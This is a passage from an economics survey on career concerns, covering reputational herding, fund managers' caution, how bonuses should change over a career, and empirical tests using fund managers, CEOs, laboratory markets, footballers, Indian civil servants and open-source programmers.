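A manager can also protect his reputation by doing what others do. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers may copy one another's investments and ignore their own information. This can be sensible for the managers even though wasteful for society.

In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to make investments whose success depends on the same conditions. Each receives a private signal about those conditions, good or bad, and neither knows whether he is talented. Suppose that talented managers all see the same signal, which is right 80 percent of the time, while each untalented manager's signal is random, with good and bad equally likely. Conditions are equally likely to be good or bad, and each manager is talented with probability 1/2.

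The first manager invests, so everyone infers that his indication was good. The second manager's indication is bad. The two indications cancel out, so he thinks success and failure are equally likely. If he declines, employers will infer that the indications disagreed. This cannot happen when both managers are talented, so his expected reputation falls to 1/3. If he invests and employers believe that his indication was good, his expected reputation is about 0.56. He therefore copies the first manager. Employers who realise this learn nothing from his choice and leave his reputation at 1/2, which is still above the 1/3 he would expect from declining.

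Scharfstein and Stein believed that the result required talented managers to make similar mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment of the same title, showed that this is necessary only in a special case. If the managers' indications are independent and conditions are equally likely to be good or bad, the second manager is indifferent between copying and declining. Suppose instead that everyone initially thinks good conditions are 60 percent likely. After one good and one bad indication, the second manager still thinks success is 60 percent likely. Copying gives him an expected reputation of about 0.48, compared with 0.42 for declining. He therefore invests even if the investment gains 1 in good conditions and loses 2 in bad ones, which gives the firm an expected loss of 0.2.

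Someone investing their own money may also copy earlier investors, because those investors' choices reveal something about what they know. Ottaviani and Sørensen call this statistical herding, as distinct from reputational herding. Copying therefore doesn't prove that people have career concerns. One way to tell the two kinds of herding apart is to compare people with more and less reputation at stake. In the model in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, people with a high reputation are less likely to herd, both because they trust their own information more and because a bad result harms them less.

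### The behaviour of fund managers

Chevalier and Ellison (1999), in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, studied 453 managers of American growth funds or growth and income funds at the start of 1992, 1993 or 1994. Fund managers suit the question because researchers can observe their ages, their returns and much of what they buy. Chevalier and Ellison followed each manager into the next year and counted a termination if he lost his fund and either disappeared from the industry or went on to manage less money. Some of these managers may have left by choice. Terminations occurred in 15.5 percent of the 1,320 cases, each of which is one manager running one fund for one year.

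Poor returns raised the chance of termination more for younger managers. If a manager of average age, about 44, earned a risk-adjusted return ten percentage points below average, his chance of termination rose by about 7 percentage points, compared with 14 for a manager ten years younger. This fits Holmström's model, in which a result counts for more early in a career.

For managers under 45, falling short of the market also mattered more than beating it. Each percentage point below the market return raised the chance of termination by about 1.7 percentage points, while each point above it lowered the chance by only 0.3. A young manager therefore had little to gain from a gamble that was as likely to put him ahead of the market as behind it. Chevalier and Ellison found no clear difference between the two effects among older managers.

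They then asked whether fund companies punished managers for being unconventional, after allowing for their returns. They measured how far each fund differed from similar funds in its industry mix, its fund-specific risk (the part not caused by movements in the whole market), and its exposure to the market's direction. The table gives the estimated change in the chance of termination, in percentage points, when a manager moved one standard deviation further from the norm, a typical amount of variation between funds.

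| Manager | Industry mix | Fund-specific risk | Exposure to the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 35, trailed the market | +4.5 | +5.5 | +3.2 |
| Aged 35, beat the market | +2.0 | +1.0 | −1.6 |
| Aged 45, trailed the market | +2.7 | +2.0 | −0.3 |
| Aged 45, beat the market | +0.4 | −2.2 | −1.9 |

Only the estimates of 4.5, 5.5 and 2.7 are statistically distinguishable from zero. All three are for managers who did badly, so the evidence that companies punished unusual choices is much stronger for those managers than for managers who did well.

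Younger managers stayed closer to the norm, as these penalties would lead us to expect. A manager ten years older than average held a portfolio with about 7 percent more fund-specific risk. One ten years younger than average was 11 or 12 percent closer to the norm on all three measures. Chevalier and Ellison also cite Owen Lamont's finding that economic forecasters moved further from the consensus as they aged, and Hong, Kubik and Solomon's finding that younger stock analysts stayed closer to it and tended to publish after their older colleagues.

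The age pattern fits herding models better than a model by Prendergast and Stole, in which young managers act boldly to show confidence in their information. Chevalier and Ellison think young fund managers probably don't know how good they are, which would explain why that model fits them poorly.

The terminations may have causes other than learning about talent. Older managers may be harder to remove because they have become entrenched. Companies may also dismiss managers to please customers, whether or not they believe in talent. Chevalier and Ellison estimate that replacing a manager after a bad year could roughly halve the resulting outflow of money. Customers who bought a growth fund may also object if it stops being one. Jeff Vinik left Fidelity's Magellan fund in 1996 after the press criticised his large holdings of technology stocks and his later move into cash and bonds, although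 the fund had beaten 80 percent of growth funds in 1995. Each of these explanations gives a young manager reason to be cautious, but not all of them involve employers learning about his ability.

The differences in behaviour are also harder to attribute to career concerns than the differences in dismissal. The data cover only four years, so they cannot separate the effect of age from the effect of generation. Chevalier and Ellison also had no information on bonuses, which might have differed by age. Selection is a less likely explanation. If companies tend to remove unconventional young managers, those who remain should be more conventional, but the older managers were less conventional than the younger ones.

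Promotion had the opposite effect, as Holmström's point about convex pay would suggest. Young managers who beat the market with an unusual mix of industries were about 2 percentage points more likely to move to a position with more money to manage. The difference is large given that only 2.8 percent of cases ended in such a move, but it is based on 38 promotions. Chevalier and Ellison expected promotion to matter more for managers of smaller, specialised funds, who had further to rise.

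*Fund Flows, Performance, Managerial Career Concerns, and Risk Taking*, a later study of a large sample of fund managers, supports the link between job security and caution. Other things equal, managers in greater danger of dismissal take less risk relative to their peers. But pay also affects their choices, so the relation between past performance and risk is roughly U-shaped. Managers well ahead of their peers tend to increase their risk, and so do those well behind, even though those behind are more likely to lose their jobs.

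## A chief executive with both a bonus and a career ahead

Chevalier and Ellison had no data on fund managers' bonuses. This matters because a firm that knows its managers have career concerns can adjust their bonuses accordingly. In *Optimal Incentive Contracts in the Presence of Career Concerns*, Gibbons and Murphy (1991) worked out how firms should make this adjustment and tested their answer on chief executives.

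Their model keeps Holmström's output equation, y = θ + e + ε, and his assumption that nobody knows the manager's ability. Unlike in Holmström's model, the manager dislikes risk, and employers can offer him a bonus as well as a salary. Each contract lasts one year and pays a fixed salary plus α for each unit of that year's output. Employers compete until they expect no profit, so the manager's expected pay equals his expected output, and he chooses the contract he likes best.

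### Deriving the two bonus rates

With two years, the solution again starts from the end. In year 2 the manager has no career left, so the best bonus rate is the one-period rate from the first section with one change. His output now depends on his unknown ability as well as on luck, and a bonus exposes him to both:

α₂ = 1 / (1 + r(V₂ + σ²)c″)

Here V₂ is the variance of everyone's beliefs about his ability at the start of year 2. In the running example, ability and luck each start with a variance of 100, so V₂ is 50 after one result. Effort costs e²/40, and if r, his dislike of risk, is 0.1, the bonus rate is 0.571. The rate would be 0.667 if everyone knew his ability.

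In year 1 an extra unit of effort raises employers' estimate of his ability by τ, so they expect τ more output from him in year 2. They also expect to pay him a share α₂ of that through his bonus, so competition raises his salary by only (1 − α₂)τ. His bonus in year 2 won't rise, because the extra effort hasn't made him any abler. If he doesn't discount the future, he works until

c′(e₁) = α₁ + (1 − α₂)τ

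The first term on the right is the explicit incentive and the second is the career concern, which is about 0.214 in the example. A large bonus later in a career therefore weakens the career concern earlier. If the manager did not mind risk, α₂ would be one, no part of his salary would depend on his reputation, and he would have no career concern.

The remaining step is to choose α₁. Call the total incentive in year 1 B, so that B = α₁ + (1 − α₂)τ. Over the two years, the uncertain part of the manager's pay is B(θ + ε₁) + α₂(θ + ε₂), which has a variance of

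B²(V₁ + σ²) + α₂²(V₁ + σ²) + 2Bα₂V₁

The last term is there because the same unknown ability affects output in both years. A small rise in B increases effort by 1/c″ times as much, and each extra unit of effort is worth 1 − B after its cost. The same rise increases the cost of risk by r[B(V₁ + σ²) + α₂V₁]. Setting the gain equal to the cost, solving for B and subtracting the career concern gives

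α₁ = 1/(1 + r(V₁ + σ²)c″) − (1 − α₂)τ − rc″α₂V₁/(1 + r(V₁ + σ²)c″)

In the example this is 0.500 − 0.214 − 0.143 = 0.143, about a quarter of the rate in year 2. The difference between the two rates has three parts.

| | Bonus rate |
|---|---|
| Year 2 | 0.571 |
| Less certainty about ability in year 1 | −0.071 |
| Career concern already provides part of the incentive | −0.214 |
| Insurance against turning out to be less able | −0.143 |
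| Year 1 | 0.143 |

The bonus is smaller for two reasons. A bonus is riskier when nobody knows much about the manager, and a manager who already works for his reputation needs less of one.

The insurance term comes from the risk a manager faces over both years. If he does badly in year 1, he loses some of his bonus and gets a lower salary in year 2. If he did badly because he is not very able, he will probably earn a smaller bonus in year 2 as well. He would like to insure against these losses, but a one-year contract cannot guarantee him a good salary later. His employer can only reduce his year 1 loss, by making his year 1 pay depend less on the result.

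If the firm ignored all this and paid the year 2 rate in both years, the manager would put in nearly 16 units of effort in year 1 instead of about 7. But their joint gain over the two years, after the costs of effort and risk, would fall from 7.4 to 3.8.

### Bonus rates over a career

Gibbons and Murphy's main conclusion is that the best contract sets the sum of explicit and implicit incentives. Career concerns weaken as retirement approaches, so bonus rates should rise. The following table extends the example to a four-year career, with rounded figures.

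| Year | Bonus rate | Career concern | Total incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.61 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.62 |

The negative rate in year 1 means the manager would pay his employer for each unit he produces. He would accept this as insurance, because a good result will raise his salary for three years and a bad one will lower it. Real employers rarely charge people for good results, so the more realistic prediction is that young managers get little or no bonus.

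Gibbons (1996), in *Incentives and Careers in Organizations*, describes the rising bonus as keeping total incentives roughly constant. Total incentives rise a good deal in this example, and in the two-year model they are always higher in the second year if the manager dislikes risk. Holmström's manager worked hardest when young, but a manager whose employers can adjust his bonus to limit his risk may work hardest just before he retires. The prediction of a rising bonus also assumes that employers compete for the manager, and bonuses can follow a different path when he has little bargaining power.

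### Chief executives close to retirement

Gibbons and Murphy tested the prediction on chief executives in the *Forbes* magazine sample who had left their firms between 1974 and 1989, because they needed to know how many years each executive had remaining. They compared how strongly pay was linked to stock-market performance at different numbers of years before departure. Rosen (1990), in *Contracts and the Market for Executives*, reports the estimates from an early version of the study. When executives had many years left, pay rose about 1 percent with a 10 percent rise in the firm's stock-market value. When they had few years left, it rose about 1.8 percent.

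The difference is in the predicted direction and proportionally large, but both links are weak in dollar terms. Gibbons cites an estimate by Jensen and Murphy that the chief executive of a typical large American firm gained at most $3 for each $1,000 added to the firm's value, a bonus rate of 0.003. Economists disagree about whether that is too little. Joseph Haubrich argued that the standard model can produce such a rate with plausible numbers, because the value of a large firm varies greatly for reasons its chief executive can't control.

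It is also unclear how well "effort" describes the problem. In his survey *Executive Compensation* (1999), Murphy argues that shareholders' main difficulty is getting a chief executive to choose actions that increase the firm's value, such as closing a failing division, rather than getting him to work harder. Rosen likewise notes that senior executives already work very long hours. Effort in the model need not mean long hours, but a career concern does not always lead a manager to make decisions that benefit shareholders, as the last section showed.

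Two other studies found the opposite pattern. An earlier paper by Murphy found that pay followed stock returns more closely in the first years of a chief executive's tenure. Barro and Barro, in *Pay, Performance, and Turnover of Bank CEOs*, found that the link weakened with experience at large American commercial banks between 1982 and 1987. Rosen objected that neither study measured the time executives had left or allowed for their shareholdings, which tend to grow with tenure. An executive who owns many shares gains directly when the price rises, so the firm has less need to reward him through pay.

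Learning about ability could also produce the opposite pattern. As an executive's record grows, each new result reveals less about his ability, so his salary should respond less to performance over time while his bonus responds more. A study of total pay will find a mixture of the two responses.

### Other reasons for a late rise in incentives

Later work has found more evidence that incentives strengthen towards the end. Gibbons mentions a study by Gompers and Lerner with similar results for venture capitalists. In *Incentive Pay Prior to CEO Turnover When Effort Choices Have Lasting Effects*, Barron and Chulkov (2022) used data on more than 3,000 American firms to measure how closely pay other than salary, shares and options followed the firm's return on assets. This part of pay is mostly bonuses and makes up a little under 30 percent of the total.

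Barron and Chulkov found that bonuses followed results more closely for chief executives who left within two years, if the departure was part of a planned succession or the executive had reached retirement age. They found no such increase before unplanned departures. This is evidence that the expected end of the job causes the increase, rather than just long tenure or some change that accompanies any departure.

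Their explanation does not involve reputation, however. Suppose that a unit of effort adds one unit to this year's profit and half a unit to next year's, and the bonus rate is 0.4 in both years. An executive who stays earns 0.6 for the extra effort, while one who leaves at the end of the year earns only 0.4. The firm would have to raise the departing executive's rate to 0.6 to give him the same incentive. Career concerns and lasting effects both predict stronger bonuses before a planned retirement, so finding them cannot show which explanation is right. An executive leaving for a similar job elsewhere would provide a better test, because he still has a reputation to protect but will not collect next year's bonus.

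Edmans, Gabaix and colleagues (2009), in *Dynamic Incentive Accounts*, give another explanation, which doesn't rely on career concerns. A risk-averse executive would prefer to receive the reward for a good year in small amounts over the rest of his career. If he has ten years left, his firm can spread the reward over ten years of pay. If he has one year left, it has to pay the whole reward at once, so his current pay depends more on current results.

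The evidence for ordinary employees is less favourable to the prediction. In *On the Role of Learning, Human Capital, and Performance Incentives for Wages*, Camargo, Lange and Pastorino (2022) used the personnel records of two firms and several public surveys of American workers to measure bonuses as a share of men's total pay. This share equals the bonus rate under their assumptions that employers compete and that bonuses are proportional to output. It eventually fell with experience in every dataset.

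They explain the fall in bonuses by letting people in their model acquire skills through work. Effort by a young worker raises output now and also makes him more productive for the rest of his career, so it is worth giving him a stronger incentive. The value of new skills declines as he gets older, and his bonus declines with it. If people did not acquire skills this way, bonuses in the model would rise with experience.

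Their estimates nevertheless support part of Gibbons and Murphy's theory. They separate the bonus rate into the effects of ordinary risk, career concerns, insurance against uncertain ability, and acquiring skills. They find that insurance is the main reason bonuses are so small, and that it matters more than the year-to-year risk most of the literature has emphasised. If employers knew more about workers' abilities at the start, workers would need less insurance and firms would offer larger bonuses. Pay could then become more unequal, even though workers faced less uncertainty about their ability.

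### When a second task reverses the pattern

Gibbons and Murphy assume that one measure captures everything the employer cares about. But a hospital, for example, may can count the patients a doctor treats without being able to prove in court how well the doctor treated them. Other hospitals may still learn about the quality of care through professional networks. A bonus then rewards the doctor for treating more patients, and career concerns encourage the doctor to treat them well. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2004), in *Career Concerns, Monetary Incentives and Job Design*, show that the bonus may need to be largest early in the doctor's career.

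Suppose that a unit of effort on either task is worth 1 to the hospital and that the doctor does not mind risk. Effort on one task makes effort on the other more tiring, so each extra unit spent on quantity reduces effort on quality by s. Let κ₁ be the career reward for a unit of effort on quantity and κ₂ the reward for a unit on quality. If the hospital raises the bonus enough to get one more unit of effort on quantity, it gains 1 − (α₁ + κ₁) from that task, after the cost of the effort. It loses s(1 − κ₂) from the other. The best bonus makes the two equal:

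α₁ = 1 − κ₁ + s(κ₂ − 1)

In the doctor's final year, both career rewards are zero and the doctor puts no effort into quality. The hospital then sets the bonus at 1, the efficient level for quantity alone.

The term −κ₁ is Gibbons and Murphy's substitution effect, and the last term is new. If κ₂ is greater than one, the doctor's career rewards quality more than it is worth to the hospital, and the hospital uses the bonus to draw some effort back to quantity. With s = 0.5, κ₁ = 0.1 and κ₂ = 1.4, the first-year bonus is 1.1, which is higher than in the final year. If κ₂ is only 0.8, the first-year bonus is 0.8, which is lower than in the final year, as in the usual pattern. Adding a second task is therefore not enough to reverse that pattern. In this example κ₂ must also exceed 1.2, which requires other employers to value talent much more highly than the hospital values effort.

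The same model gives another reason why the evidence on risk and bonuses, described in the first section, is so mixed. If the count of patients becomes less reliable, other employers judge the doctor less by it and more by quality. The doctor then has less career reason to treat many patients, so the hospital may need a larger bonus even though the count is noisier.

Career concerns can also lead an agent to work on improving a measure that poorly reflects what the principal wants. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, give the example of teachers and standardised tests. Teachers may teach to the test even if their school pays no bonus for scores, because high scores can make them look talented and lead to better pay or better classes. When career concerns favour work of little value, the principal may need to keep bonuses for other work high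 to draw the agent's attention away from the less valuable work.

Promotion raises a similar problem. An organisation that promotes whoever seems most talented will use all the information it has, and its staff will work on whatever makes them look talented. It can avoid this by promoting only on results it can verify, at the risk of promoting someone less able. Kaarbøe and Olsen suggest this may be why many organisations follow bureaucratic promotion rules.

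### When effort changes what results reveal

All these models add effort to ability, so bonuses and career concerns on the same task are substitutes. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole showed in 1999 that the relationship is different when effort multiplies ability.

Suppose that a manager's output is y = θe + ε, where θ is ability, e is effort and ε is luck. Average ability is 5, ability and luck each have a variance of 1, and effort costs e²/2. Next year's pay equals estimated ability. If employers expect effort of e*, each extra unit of output raises their estimate by e*/(e*² + 1). A unit of effort adds 5 units of output on average, so the manager's return to effort is 5e*/(e*² + 1). If employers expect no effort, they attribute all output to luck, so the return is zero and he makes no effort, as they expected. If they expect effort of 2, the return is 2, which equals the marginal cost of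 that effort, so he makes it and their expectation is again correct.

If the manager also receives a bonus of 0.1 per unit of output, a unit of effort earns him at least 0.5, so employers can no longer expect him to do nothing. Once they expect some effort, they start to learn from his output, which gives him a reason to do more. The only remaining equilibrium has effort of about 2.3. Here the bonus strengthens the career concern instead of replacing it, an effect that Kaarbøe and Olsen credit to Dewatripont and colleagues.

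Gan and Li ask what an employer should do when a small bonus is not enough to rule out the bad equilibrium. Suppose half of workers are able, but nobody, including the workers, knows which. A worker who shirks succeeds with probability 0.2, whatever his ability. A worker who works succeeds with probability 0.8 if he is able and 0.4 if he isn't. He dislikes working as much as he would dislike losing 2 in pay. Other employers will pay 6 for someone they are certain is able, and proportionately less if they are unsure.

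Working raises the average chance of success from 0.2 to 0.6, so success must be worth 2/0.4 = 5 more than failure before anyone will work. If the market expects work, success raises the probability that a worker is able from 1/2 to 2/3, a reputation worth 4, and failure lowers it to 1/4, a reputation worth 1.5. Reputation then provides 2.5 of the required 5, and a bonus of 2.5 for success is enough to provide the rest. If the market expects shirking, success and failure reveal nothing about ability, so the bonus must provide the whole 5.

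An employer who pays 2.5, the lowest bonus that could work, takes a risk because either expectation would then be self-fulfilling. She could avoid the risk by paying everyone 5, or slightly more to break ties, but Gan and Li show that it is cheaper to pay identical workers different bonuses and keep each worker's bonus private.

Suppose she offers 5 to half of the workers. They will work whatever anyone thinks of them. The market knows that she pays such bonuses but not who receives them, so it must expect at least half of the workers to work. The reputational gain from succeeding rather than failing is then worth at least 1.25, so the other half will work for a bonus of 3.75. The average bonus falls from 5 to 4.38. She can repeat this with smaller groups, using the workers with higher bonuses to support the incentives of those with lower ones.

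| Share of workers the market expects to work | Reputational gain from success | Bonus needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.00 |
| 25% | 0.71 | 4.29 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 75% | 1.80 | 3.20 |
| All | 2.50 | 2.50 |

If bonuses range continuously from 5 down to 2.5, they average about 3.74. Since 60 percent of workers succeed, the expected cost is 2.25 per worker, compared with 3 if everyone is offered 5. The employer saves a quarter of the cost and can still be sure that everyone will work.

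Varying the bonus is worthwhile only if the market learns less about ability from results when it expects shirking. If hard work allowed weaker people to do almost as well as able ones, results would be less informative when the market expected hard work. The bonus needed under that expectation would be enough whatever the market expected, so the employer would have no reason to vary it.

Unequal bonuses also require private contracts. If other employers could see that a worker had been offered 3.75, they could expect him to shirk and would therefore ignore his results, so he too would need 5. Gan and Li conclude that letting other employers see individual contracts would make bonuses equal within such a group. They also predict that pay will vary more among similar workers where future careers matter more, or where the labour market more strongly rewards the skills that make effort productive.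 They point to evidence from West Germany, where wage inequality grew as abler workers became more concentrated in better-paying firms. This evidence fits the theory but does not test it, because that concentration would raise inequality even without hidden differences in bonuses.

### Contracts that keep ability ambiguous

An employer may also be able to choose how much the market learns about a worker. In Koch and Peyrache's *Aligning Ambition and Incentives* (2008), other employers cannot see what a worker produced, but they see the terms of his contract and can check his pay and any job title or reference he received. If he was on a piece rate, they can work out his output from his pay. This can remove his career concerns when output reveals ability too clearly.

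One worker is talented and another is ordinary, and each knows their own ability but can't prove it. As before, work costs 2, it succeeds with probability 0.8 for the talented worker and 0.4 for the ordinary one, and being seen as certainly talented is worth 6. This time a worker who shirks never succeeds. The two workers also produce different amounts, whether they succeed or fail, so anyone who saw their output would know which one was talented.

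With a piece rate, everyone learns whether a worker is talented even if he doesn't work, so reputation gives him no reason to work. The employer has to offer 2.5 for success to the talented worker and 5 to the ordinary one, at a total expected cost of 4. Suppose she gives the same plain reference and no bonus to anyone who fails. A talented worker who succeeds gets an impressive job title, and an ordinary worker who succeeds gets money. A worker with the plain reference has a one-in-four chance of being talented, so the reference is worth 1.5. The talented worker will work for the title alone, because it raises the value of his reputation from 1.5 to 6. The ordinary worker now needs a bonus of 6.5, because success reveals that he is ordinary. The total expected cost falls to 2.6.

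Koch and Peyrache prove that in their model the best contract never fully reveals ability. Ambiguity about ability raises the total incentive that the employer must provide, but other employers pay for part of it. They show that this can justify paying people relative to their colleagues, even without the usual reasons, such as cancelling out luck that affects everyone.

It can also justify keeping a firm's work hidden from outsiders. If no court can verify output, the employer cannot credibly promise to pay for it, because she could claim the worker had produced little. She can still commit to a fixed pool of bonus money and award it to the better performer. Other employers will infer that the winner is probably more talented, so he gains a reputation as well as a bonus. This scheme depends on workers being able to prove what they received, whereas Gan and Li's depends on the market not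 seeing what each worker was offered.

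## Footballers, officials and laboratory subjects: does a career prospect raise effort?

Studies of chief executives' bonuses show how firms respond to career concerns, but not whether a career prospect makes anyone work harder. Holmström's model predicts that people will work harder when others know less about their ability, and less hard when they have few years of pay ahead of them. It also predicts that they will make no extra effort if nothing they do can change what others think of them.

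These predictions are hard to test. Researchers seldom see effort, only results. As Miklós-Thal and Ullrich (2016) point out in *Career Prospects and Effort Incentives*, they also can't assign career prospects at random, and people with good prospects usually differ from people without them. Koch, Morgenstern and Raab (2009) note in *Career concerns incentives* that researchers rarely know what information employers had when they judged a worker.

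Even a clear rise in effort may have a cause other than career concerns. A young lawyer who works late may want to look able, but she may also be learning the job or worrying that her firm will dismiss her. The firm may also have promised a partnership to whoever bills the most hours. That prize would motivate her even if everyone knew exactly how able she was, whereas a career concern requires others to be unsure of her ability.

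### A labour market in the laboratory

Koch and colleagues avoided most of these problems by setting up small labour markets in a laboratory. They recruited 84 students in Bonn and London and divided them into groups of three managers and four employers. In each of 12 rounds, a computer gave every manager an ability between 0 and 19 without revealing it to him. He then chose an effort between 0 and 19, with higher effort costing him more, and his result was his ability plus his effort. Employers bid for each manager, and whoever hired him earned his ability minus his wage. In half of the groups employers saw only the result, while in the other half they also saw the manager's ability.

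Employers gained nothing from effort, so a manager's only reason to exert it was to seem more able than he was. If employers could see his ability, he had no reason to exert any. If they couldn't, theory predicts an effort of 12, provided that employers never took a higher result as a sign of lower ability. Without that assumption, any effort from 0 to 12 can be an equilibrium.

When employers could not see ability, managers chose an average effort of 7.0 and made no effort in 17 percent of cases. When employers could see it, average effort was 4.2 and managers made no effort in 40 percent of cases. Employers who saw only results could not tell ability from effort, so they offered about 0.4 more for each extra unit of either. Employers who saw ability based their offers on it and ignored effort.

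This experiment provides the cleanest evidence that people work harder when others are unsure of their ability. The managers had no promotion to win and no job to lose, and they could not build skills because the computer drew a new ability every round.

The size of the effect is harder to interpret. Managers whose ability was visible should have made no effort, so their average of 4.2 suggests that many of them made mistakes. Mistakes could only raise the average, because nobody could choose less than zero. Effort in this condition fell as the rounds went on, but only to about 3. Managers in the other condition chose much less than 12, which was reasonable because employers' bids rose by less than half a unit for each extra unit of effort, making 5 the most profitable choice.

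Employers also needed practice before they allowed properly for effort. When they saw only results, 77 percent of the bids that managers accepted in the first six rounds lost the employer money, compared with 36 percent in the last six. When Koch and colleagues asked employers after round eight to estimate a manager's ability from each possible result, their estimates were about right on average.

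An earlier experiment by Bernd Irlenbusch and Dirk Sliwka found the opposite. Their managers made an average effort of 3.6 when employers could not see ability and 5.5 when they could. Employers in that experiment paid wages in both periods and benefited from effort. Koch and colleagues suggest that managers worked hard to repay generous wages and to show that they would do so again, which was easier when employers could see their effort. In support of this, employers in the earlier experiment paid more for effort they could see, while those in the later one did not. But nobody varied this one feature alone. If the explanation is right, hiding ability could raise or lower effort in a real job, depending on which motive is stronger.

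### Footballers before a tournament

Professional football comes close to assigning career prospects by chance, because players at the same club come from different countries. Miklós-Thal and Ullrich used the 2008 European Championship to test whether such prospects raise effort. In *Effort in Nomination Contests* (2010), an earlier version of their study, they followed 245 players in the top German league over two seasons. About two thirds came from countries that qualified for the tournament, so unlike their teammates from other countries, they could gain by impressing a national coach, who would choose 23 players.

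How much a player gains by trying harder depends on how close the decision is. Suppose two players compete for one place, and luck will change the gap between the coach's estimates of them by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 points. Training harder would raise the coach's estimate of a player by one point, but it would also add one percentage point to his risk of an injury that rules him out. If he is level with his rival, training harder raises his chance of selection from 50 to 53.4 percent. If he is 20 points behind, it raises his chance only from 2.3 to 2.8 percent. If he is 20 points ahead, it lowers his chance from 97.7 to 97.2 percent, so he does better not to train harder.

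Miklós-Thal and Ullrich judged each player's chances by how many of his country's last 15 matches he had played in. They compared his performance for his club before and after his country qualified, using players from other countries as a control group. After qualification, a player who had appeared in 30 percent of those matches received about 8 percent more passes per minute, touched the ball 7 percent more often and played nearly six more minutes per match.

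Players who were almost certain of selection did worse after qualification. These were the top third of players with any recent appearances, who had played in more than 64 percent of their country's matches. They received about 14 percent fewer passes and won 13 percent fewer duels, the direct contests for the ball in which players often get hurt. Players with no recent appearances showed no clear change. In the later version of the study, Miklós-Thal and Ullrich report the same rise for players with middling chances and the same fall for near-certain ones.

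The results fit the prediction that people make no extra effort when others have already made up their minds about them. Changes at a club, such as a new bonus scheme or a greater threat of dismissal, would have affected teammates of every nationality. If players had trained harder to be ready for the tournament itself, those most certain to go should have improved the most.

The comparison cannot fully separate a career concern from the wish to win a prize, because playing for one's country is both an honour and a way to impress future employers. In *Nomination Contests* (2009), the first version of the study, Miklós-Thal and Ullrich found that younger players responded more strongly to qualification. This is some evidence of a career concern, because a young player has more years in which a better reputation can raise his pay, while a veteran may value the honour just as much.

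The study also measures performance rather than effort, and performance depends partly on teammates, who decide whom to pass to, and on the club's coach, who decides who stays on the field. Only 59 of the players from qualifying countries had any recent national appearances, so the estimates for players almost certain of selection depend on a small group. The results also depend somewhat on the method. In some estimates, players with no recent appearances received fewer passes after qualification, which the theory does not predict. This effect disappeared when Miklós-Thal and Ullrich compared players at the same club in the same match.

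### Indian officials who joined too late

The Indian Administrative Service, whose few thousand officers run the country's main government departments, offers a test of what happens when a career is too short to reach the top pay grade. Officers have fixed pay and almost no risk of dismissal. They become eligible for promotion after set numbers of years and need 30 years of service to reach the top grade, which pays 25 percent more on average than the one below and raises their pensions. Until 1998 officers retired at 58, so someone who joined at 29 could not reach the top grade, however well they worked.

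Bertrand, Burgess and colleagues (2019), in *The Glittering Prizes*, asked politicians, journalists, business leaders, other officials and members of civil society groups to rate the effectiveness of officers they knew on a scale from 1 to 5. They collected nearly 18,000 ratings of 1,472 officers. Among officers who joined before 1998, each extra year of age at entry lowered the rating by 0.013. An officer who joined at 30 therefore scored about 0.1 lower than one who joined at 22, and the average rating was 3.7. The study compared officers who joined in the same year and state, and adjusted for their education, exam results and previous jobs.

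The difference is small, and older recruits may be less suited to the work. If age were the cause, ratings should fall steadily with age at entry, whereas an officer's chance of reaching the top falls steeply between the entry ages of 24 and 27 and changes little on either side. Bertrand and colleagues allowed for a steady effect of age and still found that officers with better chances got higher ratings. Moving from no chance of reaching the top to certainty raised the rating by about 0.25, although the estimate is imprecise.

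They then used a 1998 reform that raised the retirement age to 60, which allowed some late entrants to reach the top. Among officers who joined after the reform, older entrants no longer had lower ratings, and the improvement was concentrated at the entry ages where the reform had removed the barrier. This makes skill-building a less likely explanation, because the reform gave every officer two more years to use new skills.

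For these later recruits, the effect of age at entry changed by more than the theory predicts. Each extra year of age raised the rating by 0.027, even though older entrants still had worse prospects than younger ones. This reversal may be due to chance, since the group has only about 2,200 ratings. A more serious problem is that the reform also applied to everyone already in the service. When Bertrand and colleagues collected their ratings in 2012 and 2013, the earlier recruits had been working under the new rule for 14 years too. The comparison therefore depends on the earlier recruits' reputations from before 1998 still affecting their ratings. Bertrand and colleagues do find that ratings reflect past as well as recent conduct.

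The reform may also have changed who applied. In an experiment reported in *Do-Gooders and Go-Getters*, Ashraf, Bandiera and Lee (2015) worked with the Zambian government to recruit for a new community health job, and emphasised its career prospects in some places but not others. The advertisements that stressed a career attracted people who later made 29 percent more household visits than the other recruits. The difference came from who took the job, so someone who simply compared jobs with and without career prospects could easily mistake it for an effect on effort.

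Bertrand and colleagues addressed selection by looking at suspensions among officers who had all joined before the reform. Before 1998, officers who could not reach the top were more likely than others to be suspended, but this was not the case afterwards. Suspensions have dates, so this test also avoids the problem with the ratings. They also used the nearly random assignment of officers to states. Officers who happened to join alongside a larger number of younger colleagues, and so had stronger rivals for the top posts, got lower ratings for effectiveness. This effect was also weaker after the reform.

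Together these tests are good evidence that officials work less well when they have no prospect of promotion, but weaker evidence that learning about ability is the reason. In Bertrand and colleagues' model, better work raises an officer's chance of promotion without anyone revising their opinion of his ability. A prize for high output would produce the same pattern.

### Programmers looking for work

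Many programmers contribute unpaid work to open-source software, which anyone can use and inspect. In *Career Concerns As Public Good*, Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck (2024; published in a journal in 2025) examined about 22,900 programmers who moved to another city, roughly a third of whom changed employer at the same time. If programmers use open-source work to impress employers, those moving for a job should do more of it while they are looking.

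In the months before the move, these programmers' activity on public projects they worked on alone was about 12 percent higher than that of the other movers, after allowing for the usual difference between the groups. The increase was largest early in the search, when people prepare their applications. Assuming that programmers change jobs every three years, Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck estimate that such searches account for about 5 percent of all open-source activity.

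Programmers who joined the biggest technology companies showed no such increase, possibly because those companies rely more on their own tests and give less weight to a candidate's past output.

Because the work was unpaid, neither a bonus nor a promotion at the old firm explains the increase. Comparing movers with other movers also controls for the disruption of relocating. But people about to leave a job may neglect it and so have more time for their own projects. Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck also had to infer job changes from online profiles observed only about every six months. And unlike Holmström's manager, programmers may already know their own ability, in which case they are revealing it to employers rather than learning about it alongside them.

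The extra work was concentrated in the best-paid programming languages, and other users bookmarked and copied these projects less often than usual. This is consistent with people trying to impress employers rather than help other programmers, but also with people learning a well-paid language in time for an interview.

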